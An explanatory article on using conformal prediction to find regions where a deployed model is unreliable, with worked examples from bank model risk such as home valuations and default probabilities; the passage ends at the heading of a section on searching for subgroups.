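# Using conformal prediction to find where a deployed model is unreliable, with examples from bank model risk

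## What is conformal prediction, and why would a bank use it to find where a model is unreliable?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a range of plausible outcomes around a predictive model's output. For a model that estimates a number, such as the price of a home, the range is an interval. For a model that chooses among labels, such as "repays" and "defaults", it is a set of labels. The user decides how often the range may miss the true outcome, commonly 10% of the time, and the method sets the size of the range using the model's errors on other cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the ranges then miss no more often than the user allowed, averaged over cases, even if the model is poor. Computer scientists began developing the method in the late 1990s. Some banking specialists now recommend it for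 checking the models behind credit decisions, especially for finding the kinds of cases where a model's output is least reliable.

Those cases are easy to miss, because the usual summary of a model's accuracy is an average. In an invented example, a model valued 19 homes that have since sold. The table gives the absolute error for each home, which is the size of the difference between the model's estimate and the sale price, in thousands of dollars.

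| Location | Homes | Absolute errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 12 | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20 | 10.9 |
| Rural | 7 | 18, 25, 31, 38, 44, 52, 70 | 39.7 |
| All | 19 | | 21.5 |

The model's average error of $21,500 describes neither group, since it is about double the typical urban error and about half the typical rural one. This matters because a bank lends against one home at a time. Suppose the model values a home at $300,000 and the bank lends 80% of that, or $240,000. If the home is urban and the model has overvalued it by the urban average, the home is worth about $289,000 and the loan is 83% of its value. If the home is rural and the model has overvalued it by the rural average, the home is worth about $260,000 and the loan is 92% of its value. The bank's cushion is then about $20,000 instead of $60,000, a risk that can't be seen from the overall average.

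Rural homes are an example of a region, meaning a set of inputs defined by conditions on the features, such as "rural, and above a given size". The possible harm from lending on a bad valuation is an example of model risk, the possibility of harm, mainly financial, from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Banks try to control this risk through validation, a critical review of whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. Both definitions follow the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance replaced the earlier American guidance in April 2026.

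Validators have long looked for a model's weak regions by breaking down its errors by segment. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, give the example of a credit model that is accurate for borrowers with credit scores between 600 and 750 but fails below 500 or above 800. This breakdown needs outcomes, so it covers only past cases. Conformal prediction gives each new case an interval before the outcome is known, and a wide interval can prompt a second look before the bank decides. Sudjianto and Zhang list conformal prediction among the tools for judging how reliable a model's outputs are, and *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) uses it to search for parts of a dataset where a model does unusually well or badly. Conformal prediction needs only a model's outputs and the outcomes that followed, so a bank can apply it to a vendor's model without seeing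 its code.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, whose name refers to a split of the data. It has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled cases (those with known outcomes) into two parts. Train the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration set, out of training altogether.
2. Give each case in the calibration set a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the outcome fits the model's output for that case. For a model that estimates a number, the simplest score is the absolute error.
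3. Choose the miscoverage level, alpha, which is the share of cases that may fall outside the interval. With n calibration cases, sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick out the one whose rank is ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, report the interval from the model's output minus q to the model's output plus q.

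The second step can use many different scores. Shafer and Vovk, in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), require only that the score measure how different a new example is from old ones. Whatever the score, the last step keeps every possible outcome whose score for this case is at most q. With the absolute error, these are the outcomes within q of the model's output.

For the 19 homes and an alpha of 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Sorted together, the errors in thousands of dollars are 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 25, 31, 38, 44, 52 and 70, and the 18th is 52. Every home the model values from now on therefore gets an interval of plus or minus $52,000. For example, a home valued at $300,000 has a prediction interval from $248,000 to $352,000.

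A bank that accepts more misses gets a shorter interval. At an alpha of 0.2, the rank falls to 16 and the margin to $38,000. At 0.05, the rank is 19 and the margin is the largest error, $70,000. Below 0.05, the method needs a 20th score but the calibration set has only 19, so the interval has to cover every possible price, which is valid but useless. At an alpha of 0.1, a finite interval needs at least nine calibration cases.

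The model can be very crude. In *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, Paul and Schaffer (2024) use one with no features, which simply predicts the mean of ten training numbers, 102.77. They hold back ten more numbers for calibration and set alpha at 0.5. The rank is 5.5, which rounds up to 6, and the sixth smallest absolute error is 8.24. Steps 3 and 4 therefore give the interval 102.77 plus or minus 8.24.

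Holding cases back for calibration leaves fewer to train the model on, but the training cases can't be reused for calibration. A flexible model fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its errors on them are too small, and an interval built from those errors would be too short.

### Why the interval covers as often as it should

We can follow the proof using the 19 homes and a twentieth that the model has just valued. The new home hasn't sold yet, so nobody knows the model's error on it. We assume that this home is no different in kind from the other 19, so its error could equally well have come anywhere in the list. For simplicity, we also assume that no two errors are equal. Then the new error's rank among all 20 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20.

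The 18th smallest of the original 19 errors is 52. If the new error is smaller than 52, at most 17 of the original errors are below it, so it is among the 18 smallest of the 20. If it is larger than 52, at least 18 of them are below it, so it ranks 19th or 20th. The sale price therefore falls inside the interval exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90%.

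For any n and alpha, the same reasoning gives a coverage of ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)) / (n + 1). This is at least 1 − alpha and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The recipe uses n + 1 because the new home is ranked along with the n calibration homes. This is also why the $52,000 margin covers 18 of the 19 calibration homes, almost 95%, while the guarantee for a new home is 90%.

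The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, which makes q large and the intervals wide enough to compensate. The proof holds for a finite calibration set, even a tiny one, and guarantees marginal coverage, which is the share of all cases whose true outcome lies in the interval.

The 90% is an average over new homes and over all the calibration sets the bank might have collected. In practice the bank collects one set and uses the q calculated from it, so its actual coverage may be above or below 90%, and the difference tends to be larger when the set is small. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the distribution of this coverage, a formula due to Vladimir Vovk. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, it is a beta distribution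 with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration cases and l is (n + 1) × alpha rounded down. For 19 homes and an alpha of 0.1, the parameters are 18 and 2. The mean is 90%, but the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and there is roughly an 8% chance that the bank's intervals will cover fewer than 80% of homes in the long run. With 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many.

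The proof needs only one assumption, exchangeability, which the phrase "no different in kind" described informally. It means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but exchangeability is somewhat weaker than independence. A validator who draws loans at random from a closed file without replacement has an exchangeable sample, even though each draw changes what remains.

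Exchangeability fails when a case's position in the sequence carries information. If prices are climbing, a home that sells next year is not interchangeable with those that sold last year, and Paul and Schaffer warn that the basic method needs modification for time series. Selection can also break exchangeability, though less visibly. A bank finds out whether a loan defaults only if it granted the loan, so its calibration set contains only applicants it approved. Those applicants may be exchangeable with the next approved borrower, but probably not with the next person to apply. No test on the calibration set alone can establish whether exchangeability holds, because the assumption also covers future cases.

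### When the outcome is yes or no

Many bank models estimate a probability rather than a price or amount, most often the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay. The same method works for these models once there is a score for the labels, which are 0 for "repays" and 1 for "defaults". Angelopoulos and Bates use one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A borrower with a PD of 0.05 who repays gets a score of 0.05, and one with the same PD who defaults gets 0.95. The bank sorts the calibration scores and finds q at the same rank as before. For a new applicant, it keeps each label whose score is no larger than q, and these labels form the prediction set.

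With two labels, there are four possible sets: {0}, {1}, {0, 1} and the empty set. The table shows which set each of three applicants gets under two invented values of q.

| PD | Score of 0 (repays) | Score of 1 (defaults) | Set if q = 0.70 | Set if q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | {0} | {0} |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | {0, 1} | empty |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | {1} | {1} |

A set with one label is a definite answer. The set {0, 1} means that the bank cannot rule out either outcome at the chosen alpha. The empty set is stranger, because the applicant will either repay or default. It appears when both labels have scores above q, and the table shows that the same applicant can get an empty set at one q and both labels at a larger one. An applicant's two scores always add up to 1, so the set contains at least one label when q is above one half and at most one when q is below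 it. q falls below one half when the model gave the true label more than half of the probability in nearly all the calibration cases. Empty sets therefore occur when the model is right more often than the chosen alpha requires, and a small enough alpha removes them. Changing the rule can also prevent them. For a related score, which adds up probabilities from the most likely label downwards, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that always includes the most likely label.

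A 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure's sets are correct over many patients or borrowers, and the chance that one particular set is correct may be higher or lower. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) defines a set as correct if it contains the true outcome. If the outcome must be 0 or 1, the set {0, 1} is therefore always correct and the empty set never is, whatever the confidence level. The paper's medical example overstates the guarantee when it says that a set of two diseases at 95% confidence means that the patient has one or the other with 95% probability.

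### Where the method came from

The field began with the idea of trying out each label on a new case, which is older than the recipe above. Gammerman (2025), published in *Machine Learning*, is the text of a 1996 inaugural lecture at Royal Holloway, University of London, with some new remarks. The department was then working on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of points by the boundary with the widest possible margin. The points that fix the position of the margin are called support vectors, and there are usually few of them. The classifier treats everything on one side of the boundary as black and everything on the other as white, and Gammerman wanted shades of grey near the boundary to express confidence.

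*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), first presented at a conference in 1998, gives a way to calculate the confidence of a single prediction. The method adds the new point to the training data and fits the classifier twice, once with each possible label for that point. Suppose the new point becomes a support vector when it is labelled "white", and only 5% of all the points in that fit are support vectors. If the new point were no different from the rest, it would have had only a 5% chance of being one of them. The label "white" therefore looks implausible, and "black" is given a confidence of 95%. This is an earlier form of the rank argument.

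Gammerman and colleagues' new method was a worse classifier than the ordinary support vector machine. On 100 handwritten digits, each a 2 or a 7, it made five errors and left one case undecided, while the support vector machine made one error. They concluded that the support vector machine should make the prediction and their method should supply the confidence. Conformal prediction still mostly divides the work this way, but any model can take the place of the support vector machine. Gammerman and colleagues also reported a second number, the "possibility" of the data, which is low when the new point fits badly under both labels. A low possibility corresponds closely to what is now called an empty prediction set, and predictions for such points were typically very poor in their experiments.

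Full conformal prediction, as the version that tries each candidate outcome is now called, refits the model for every candidate. This is manageable when the outcome has only two labels, but a price can take many values. Paul and Schaffer try a grid of whole numbers on their small dataset, recalculating the mean each time, and get an interval from 93 to 105. With a large model and thousands of homes, this soon becomes impractical. The split version fits the model only once. According to the history in Angelopoulos and colleagues, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gathered the theory into a book in 2005. The same history traces some of the ideas to the statistician Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance regions in the early 1940s. Statisticians took a wider interest only in the 2010s.

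### One width for every home

The $52,000 margin is correct for the 19 homes in the sense that the proof requires, but it doesn't help find regions where the model is weak. An urban home and a rural home that the model values at $300,000 get the same interval, and a map of the interval widths would show the same value everywhere. The largest urban error in the calibration set is $20,000, so the urban interval extends more than two and a half times as far as it needed to for any urban home in the set. The rural interval has the same width and already misses one home in seven. The individual errors contained this difference between the two groups, but Step 3 discarded it by reducing the 19 scores to one number.

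Marginal coverage can reach its target even when the sets fail for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which the sets always cover the outcomes of one group, made up of 90% of people, and never cover those of the remaining 10%. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%, so coverage within a region needs separate treatment. The yes/no sets can also fail to reveal an unreliable region. With the score used above, the set depends only on the PD, so two applicants with the same PD get the same set even if one comes from a region where the model's probabilities are badly off.

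Sudjianto and Zhang want validators to find regions where uncertainty is high. They describe split conformal prediction in three steps based on residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. With the plain absolute error, these steps cannot find such regions because the prediction intervals all have the same width. Sudjianto and Zhang also mention conformal prediction with quantile regression, which can find them because it lets the width vary with the inputs.

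Even when the width varies, errors in a region can be large for two different reasons. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) begins with the standard equation Y = f(X) + ε, in which the outcome Y is the sum of a true relationship f with the features X and a random term ε. The random term is outcome noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation that the available features cannot explain. Two farmhouses with the same recorded size, age and postcode may sell for very different sums because one has a failing well, and if the data have no column for wells, no model can tell the houses apart. The bank has only an estimate of f, and the gap between that estimate and the true f is model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would remove. A model trained on few rural sales, for example, may have learned the wrong price for an acre of land.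 More rural sales would reduce the ignorance but not the noise, while a new column for wells would let a model learn some of what is now noise. The error on any one home is the gap plus the noise, and the calibration set records only the total, so the seven rural errors, from $18,000 to $70,000, could come almost entirely from either.

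## Why is the interval wider for some inputs than for others?

If the nonconformity score is the plain absolute error, every input gets an interval of the same width. To get different widths, the bank needs a score that includes an estimate of how far off the model is likely to be, made from the features alone. That estimate usually comes from an auxiliary model. Calibration then multiplies all the estimates by the same factor, or adds the same amount to each, until the intervals cover enough cases. The differences in width between inputs therefore reflect what the auxiliary model has learned.

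### Dividing each error by an estimate of difficulty

The simplest change is to compare each error with the error the bank expected for that kind of case. Let f(x) be the model's output for a case with features x, y the outcome, and u(x) a positive estimate of difficulty.

1. Fit u on labelled cases outside the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case the score |y − f(x)| / u(x).
3. Find q at the same rank as before.
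4. For a new case, report the interval from f(x) − q × u(x) to f(x) + q × u(x).

Suppose the bank expects errors of about $10,000 on urban homes and $40,000 on rural ones, based on earlier sales. Dividing each of the 19 calibration errors by the estimate for that type of home gives the following scores.

| Location | u | Scaled errors | Margin at q = 1.75 ($ thousands) | Homes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
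| Urban | 10 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 | 17.5 | 11 of 12 |
| Rural | 40 | 0.45, 0.625, 0.775, 0.95, 1.1, 1.3, 1.75 | 70 | 7 of 7 |

The 18th smallest of the 19 scores is 1.75, which gives margins of $17,500 for urban homes and $70,000 for rural ones. The intervals still cover 18 of the 19 homes, but the one they miss is now urban. The average margin falls from $52,000 to about $37,000. The guarantee for a new home remains 90%, because the rank argument works for any score the bank fixed before it looked at the calibration set.

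Only the ratio between the difficulty estimates matters. If the bank had used 20 and 80, every score would have halved, q would have been 0.875, and the margins would have been the same. *Conformal risk control for model-form uncertainty in parametric non-intrusive reduced-order models* (2026) makes this point about engineering simulations, where calibrated bands stay the same when every difficulty estimate is multiplied by the same number. Calibration can therefore correct the margins if the bank underestimates all its errors by half, but not if it misjudges which homes are hard to value.

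A common choice for the estimate u is a regression that predicts the size of the error from the features. For homes, the regression could also use the model's errors on nearby sales. Angelopoulos and Bates list other options, including how much several models disagree and how much a model's output changes when small random noise is added to its input.

### Conformalized quantile regression

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduces CQR, a method that estimates the two ends of the interval directly. It starts with quantile regression, which learns how a chosen quantile of the outcome changes with the features. For an alpha of 0.1, the bank fits lo(x), the price that only 5% of homes with features x fall below, and hi(x), the price that only 5% exceed.

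Quantile regression estimates these values by minimizing a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each dollar the estimate falls below the price and 0.05 for each dollar it exceeds the price. Raising the estimate by a dollar therefore lowers the average penalty by 0.95 times the share of homes priced above the estimate and raises it by 0.05 times the share priced below. The two effects cancel when 5% of prices lie above the estimate.

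The fitted quantiles may be wrong, so CQR uses the calibration set to correct them. The score is the larger of lo(x) − y and y − hi(x). Suppose the quantiles for a rural home are $240,000 and $350,000. If it sells for $362,000, its score is $12,000, because the price is $12,000 above the upper quantile. If it sells for $300,000, its score is −$50,000, because the price is $50,000 inside the nearer quantile. The bank finds q as before and reports the interval from lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q, so a negative q shrinks the intervals. If q is $6,000, the rural interval becomes $234,000 to $356,000, and an urban home with quantiles of $285,000 and $315,000 gets $279,000 to $321,000.

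CQR adds the same 2q to every interval's width, and the scaled method multiplies every u(x) by the same number, so neither correction changes which homes have the wider intervals.

These formulas don't use the bank's valuation model. CQR widths show how spread out a new pair of models estimates prices to be for homes with given features, and the bank's own valuation may even fall outside the interval. CQR suits a bank that is still building its model and can train the quantile models as part of it, but it is an indirect check on a model already in use.

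### Quantiles of a finished model's errors

A variant of CQR uses the finished model f and fits the quantiles to its residuals, r = y − f(x). PiML's *Reliability*, a documentation page for a Python toolbox that tests models, gives the formulas. The bank fits a lower quantile g_lo(x) and an upper quantile g_hi(x) of the residuals, scores each calibration case by the larger of g_lo(x) − r and r − g_hi(x), and finds q from these scores. The interval runs from f(x) + g_lo(x) − q to f(x) + g_hi(x) + q. This is CQR with f(x) + g_lo(x) and f(x) + g_hi(x) as the fitted quantiles, so the same coverage guarantee applies.

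Residuals keep their sign, so a consistent error shifts the interval instead of widening it. If the model nearly always overvalues farmhouses, by up to $60,000, then a farmhouse valued at $300,000 gets an interval from about $240,000 to $300,000 before the correction. Scaled absolute errors would produce an interval centred on $300,000 and about twice as wide. A validator who uses residual quantiles should therefore check where each interval sits relative to the model's output, as well as how wide it is.

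### Adaptive prediction sets for several classes

Some bank models choose among more than two labels, such as whether a loan will be current, late or in default a year from now. The score from the yes/no case, one minus the probability of the true label, still works. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it gives the smallest prediction sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) attributes this problem to using the same probability threshold for easy and hard cases.

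"Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage" (2020) proposes the method known as adaptive prediction sets (APS). For each calibration case, the bank sorts the labels from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true label. The total is that case's score, and the bank uses these scores to set a cutoff, q. For a new case, it adds labels in the same order until their total probability reaches q. Suppose q is 0.9. A loan with probabilities of 0.95 for current, 0.04 for late and 0.01 for default gets one label. A loan with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets all three, because the first two add up to only 0.80.

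The original version multiplies the last probability in the total by a random number between 0 and 1. This brings coverage closer to the target, but the same loan can then get different sets on different days. A bank that wants reproducible results can leave out the random number and accept somewhat larger sets.

APS determines set sizes from the classifier's own probabilities, without an auxiliary model. If the classifier is confidently wrong about some type of loan, those loans get small sets.

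### What each construction needs

| Construction | What makes the width vary | Labelled data besides the calibration set | Can it be added to a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled errors | Estimated size of the error | Cases the model did not train on | Yes |
| CQR | Gap between two quantiles of the outcome | A full training set | No, it needs newly trained quantile models |
| Residual quantiles | Gap between two quantiles of the residuals | Cases the model did not train on | Yes |
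| APS | The classifier's probabilities | None | Yes, if the model outputs probabilities |

The auxiliary model must learn from cases that the main model did not train on, because the main model's errors on its training cases are too small. Romano and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a neural network fits its training data almost perfectly, so the auxiliary model cannot learn from those errors which inputs are hard to predict.

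If the bank can retrain its model, it can avoid this problem without giving up data. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, divides the training set into five parts, trains a copy of the model on four of them, and records its errors on the fifth. He repeats this until every training case has an error from a copy that was not trained on it. Boruah warns that without this step, the scaled method's intervals move back towards a constant width. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) reports that a similar procedure improved coverage for particular kinds of input, but required training several extra models.

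A bank that cannot retrain a vendor's model needs fresh labelled cases. PiML uses 40% of its held-out data to fit the residual quantiles, 20% to calibrate and 40% to check the result. With 2,000 recent sales, the split would be 800, 400 and 800.

### When the auxiliary model is poor

Suppose the bank swaps its two difficulty estimates and uses 40 for urban homes and 10 for rural ones. The urban scores now run from 0.1 to 0.5 and the rural scores from 1.8 to 7.0. The 18th smallest score is 5.2, so the intervals are plus or minus $208,000 for urban homes and plus or minus $52,000 for rural homes. These intervals also cover 18 of the 19 homes, and the guarantee for a new home is still 90%. But they are wider for urban homes, where the model's errors are generally smaller, so a validator who relied on interval width would investigate the urban homes instead of the rural ones.

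The average margin has risen to about $151,000, which is at least a warning sign. An auxiliary model with useless features is harder to notice, because it may give every case roughly the same difficulty, and the map would then show the model as about equally reliable everywhere. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared eight conformal methods on scores from AI models acting as judges, using the same five features for each. Methods that estimated the whole distribution of the outcome coped better with weak features than direct quantile regression did.

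### How well the constructions adapt in recent tests

Boruah's small experiment produced both a good map of where the model is unreliable and a misleading one. It used 437 steel samples, a model that predicts the stress each steel can withstand under repeated loading, and 50 random splits of the data. The table groups the test samples by predicted strength and gives each group's coverage (the target is 90%) and average interval width in megapascals (MPa).

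| Predicted strength | Constant width | Scaled errors | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.9%, 98 | 90.7%, 72 | 90.8%, 200 |
| Second quarter | 97.4%, 98 | 94.0%, 65 | 98.8%, 138 |
| Third quarter | 96.6%, 98 | 90.1%, 70 | 97.1%, 116 |
| Highest quarter | 75.8%, 98 | 87.2%, 170 | 81.6%, 342 |

The model's errors were about 2.7 times as spread out in the highest quarter as in the rest. The scaled intervals followed this pattern closely, and their average width, 95 MPa, was slightly below that of the constant-width intervals. CQR also gave the strongest steels the widest intervals, but it gave the weakest steels the second widest. The constant-width intervals missed least often on the weakest steels, so a validator using the CQR map would have raised a false alarm about those steels.

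Boruah blames the quantile estimates, which covered only 76.5% of samples before calibration. Each quantile model had roughly 260 training samples, only about 13 of which would lie beyond a 5% quantile. A single correction then widened every interval to make up for the worst ones. Boruah expects CQR to be more competitive with better quantile estimates.

Romano and colleagues had found the opposite order in the paper that introduced CQR. Across 11 datasets, with neural networks and outcomes rescaled to a common size, they reported average widths of 2.16 for constant intervals, 1.81 for scaled errors and 1.40 for CQR. However, their scaled method learned difficulty from training errors, the weakness that Boruah's five-part procedure removes. The theory behind CQR also favours large samples. Sesia and Candès (2019) prove in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that,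 under some extra assumptions, CQR becomes efficient as the data grow. Neither experiment settles which method would rank a bank's cases better, so a bank with few sales in its weak regions should try both.

Newer quantile methods have also outperformed CQR in some tests. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) reports one experiment with a sample size of 5,000 in which CQR intervals had an average width of 5.35 and a conditional coverage (coverage for particular kinds of input) of 87.5%. The paper's own method had an average width of 3.78 and a conditional coverage of 89.5%. More data did not narrow the CQR intervals, which had averaged 5.17 at a sample size of 500.

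*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) measures adaptation by training a classifier to predict, from the features, whether the outcome will fall inside the interval. If coverage were 90% for every kind of input, no classifier could do better than always predicting a 90% probability, so a classifier that does better is evidence of uneven coverage. On 12 datasets, the methods designed for even coverage came closest to it. More even coverage often required larger prediction sets.

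For classifiers, Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, tested nine models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They judged a photograph difficult if a little added noise changed the model's output a lot, then grouped the photographs by difficulty and compared coverage across the groups. With the plain probability score, coverage in the worst group missed the 90% target by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 6.5 points for APS. RAPS and SAPS, two later variants of APS that aim for smaller sets, missed by about 15 points. RAPS penalises labels far down the ranking, which discourages the large sets that would signal a hard case. On average, the size of the APS sets also tracked difficulty better than the size of the plain-score sets, but with the network ResNet50 the plain-score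 sets tracked it better.

Prediction sets can grow with difficulty and still be too small to contain the true label. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) used the plain score on ImageNet with an alpha of 2.5%. Sets averaged 4.3 labels for photographs whose true label the model ranked first, and 17.6 for those whose true label it ranked between 26th and 50th. Coverage in the harder group was only 4%. That figure overstates the problem, because a set of the 18 most probable labels cannot contain one ranked 26th, and nobody knows the true label's rank in advance. The growth in set size is more useful to a validator, who sees only the size.

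### Why shorter intervals are not always better

Once methods have the right coverage, researchers usually compare them by the average size of their prediction sets or intervals. For example, *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) treats a smaller average set size as better. However, *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* proves that no bounded interval that is valid for every distribution has the shortest possible average length.

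*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that average length can also reward a useless method. In its example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Two doctors, Alice and Bob, predict recovery times. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random three quarters of patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero years". Bob's intervals are right for 75% of the 80% who recover within five years, or 60% of all patients, the same as Alice's. His average length is 3.75 years and hers is four, so he scores better on the usual measure, even though he tells a quarter of patients, whatever their condition, that they will recover at once.

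The general recipe, which Min and colleagues call the Prejudicial Trick, gives each case an empty or zero-length interval with probability 1 − p. The other cases get an interval with a smaller miscoverage level, 1 − (1 − alpha)/p, which restores the overall coverage. The trick reduces the average length when the extra coverage adds little length to those intervals. Min and colleagues tested it on ten datasets after biasing the outcomes to imitate a misspecified model, and it reduced the average length on nine. On the 19 homes, with p at 0.95, it would raise the average margin from $52,000 to $66,500, because the remaining homes would need the largest error, $70,000, as their margin.

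The trick is an extreme form of the scaled method in which the difficulty estimate is randomly either almost zero or a larger constant. Ordinary difficulty models can have a mild version of this problem, because many use random numbers in training. A bank that retrained such a model several times and kept the run with the shortest intervals would reduce the average interval length without learning anything about its homes.

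As a remedy, Min and colleagues propose also reporting a number called interval stability. The bank runs the whole method repeatedly with the same calibration set, calculates the variance of each case's interval length across the runs, and averages these variances over cases. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability, and constant-width intervals score zero. On the ten datasets, the trick scored between 0.58 and 1.26, and scaled errors with a retrained difficulty model scored between 0.01 and 1.41. A high score shows that another run could produce a different map of where the model is unreliable, but it does not prove that a method relies on the trick, because the two ranges overlap.

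A low score is even weaker evidence. If Bob chose his unlucky quarter by birthday instead of at random, each patient would get the same answer every time, and the score would be zero. The upside-down map of the 19 homes would also score zero, because its estimates of 40 and 10 are fixed.

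## How are wide intervals turned into a description of a region?

When interval widths vary from case to case, a bank that keeps 800 recent sales for checking its intervals gets 800 widths. To turn them into a finding such as "the model is unreliable for homes with more than five acres", the validator has to connect the widths to the features of the homes.

### Comparing the wide-interval cases with the rest

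PiML, whose developers come from bank model validation, describes regions with wide intervals by comparing two groups of cases. It builds the intervals from residual quantiles, then runs the rest of its reliability test on the 40% of the held-out data it keeps for evaluation.

1. Calculate the average interval width and multiply it by a chosen number, which is 1.1 in PiML's example.
2. Label a case "unreliable" if its interval is at least that wide, and "reliable" otherwise.
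3. For each feature, measure how much its distribution differs between the two groups, and rank the features by this difference.
4. Take a feature near the top of the ranking, divide its values into bins, and plot the average width in each bin.

The default measure in step 3 is the population stability index (PSI). Banks mostly use PSI to compare datasets. ValidMind's *PopulationStabilityIndex*, a documentation page from a vendor of validation software, gives the typical cases: a development dataset against a validation dataset, or data from two different periods. PiML applies the same index to two groups within one dataset. If u_i is the share of unreliable cases that fall in bin i, and r_i is the share of reliable cases in that bin, then

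PSI = Σ (u_i − r_i) × ln(u_i / r_i),

where the sum runs over all the bins. The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and PSI is zero only when the shares match in every bin.

In an invented example, 200 of the bank's 800 homes have intervals above the threshold. The table compares these homes with the other 600 by the amount of land.

| Land | Reliable (600 homes) | Unreliable (200 homes) | Term in the sum |
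|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 acre | 75% | 25% | 0.549 |
| 1 to 5 acres | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Over 5 acres | 5% | 40% | 0.728 |

The PSI for land is 1.36. If the shares of homes in three age bands are 40%, 35% and 25% among the reliable cases and 35%, 35% and 30% among the unreliable ones, the PSI for age is only 0.02, so land ranks far higher. Swapping the two groups leaves the PSI unchanged, so the plot in step 4 is used to show which homes have the wide intervals.

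The choice of bins can change the ranking. PiML uses bins of equal width by default. If the largest farm in the data has 500 acres, ten such bins put every home with less than 50 acres into the first bin, and the difference in the table disappears. PiML's option to use bins with equal numbers of cases avoids this. If a bin is empty, the logarithm is undefined and the software has to substitute some small share. PiML also offers two other distances, WD1 (the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other) and KS (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions).

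### The bike-rental demonstration

PiML's example of the test uses public bike-rental data, not bank data. A boosted-tree model estimates the number of rentals from features such as the hour of the day. With alpha at 0.1, PiML reports a coverage of 0.9014 and an average width of 0.2231. The width can't be in bikes, so the toolbox has evidently rescaled the outcome.

Multiplying the average width by 1.1 gives a threshold of 0.2454. The text of PiML's guide uses an average of 0.233 instead, which gives 0.2563. The difference is small, but a case with a width of 0.25 counts as unreliable only under the first threshold.

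The hour of the day had the largest PSI of all the features. When PiML divided the hours into ten bins, the average width exceeded the threshold during rush hours. According to the guide, this agrees with the toolbox's separate test for weak spots, but the link between hour and width may not be causal. Rush-hour intervals may be wider because more people rent bikes then, and errors often grow with the quantity being estimated. A validator could check this by dividing each width by the model's output. If the rush-hour intervals are no longer unusually wide, the model is about as accurate in percentage terms during rush hours as at other times.

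PiML has a successor called MoDeVa, short for "model development and validation". Agus Sudjianto announced it in a notice dated March 30, 2025 on SelfExplainML's GitHub page, *PiML Toolbox*. The vendor's product page, Solytics Partners' *MoDeVa*, lists reliability testing among the modules and describes it as evaluating prediction uncertainty. The package page for MoDeVa 2.1.0, released in July 2026 under a proprietary licence, does not explain how the reliability test works. It is therefore unclear whether MoDeVa changed the test, and PiML's split, threshold and distance measure may no longer apply for a bank that has switched.

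### What a one-feature comparison can miss

Sometimes a feature matters only in combination with another. Suppose the 800 homes include 200 each of old homes on small plots, new homes on small plots, old homes on large plots, and new homes on large plots. The intervals are wide for old homes on small plots and new homes on large plots, and narrow for the rest. Half of the homes with wide intervals are old and half are on large plots, and the same is true of the homes with narrow intervals. So the PSI is zero for both features and both graphs are flat, even though half of the homes have wide intervals.

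Finding this pattern requires conditions on two features at once. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* searches for such combinations of conditions automatically. Exceptional model mining is a branch of data mining that looks for subgroups, described by simple conditions, in which a relationship or quantity is unusual. Here the quantity is the width of the interval or the number of labels in the set.

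### Searching for subgroups

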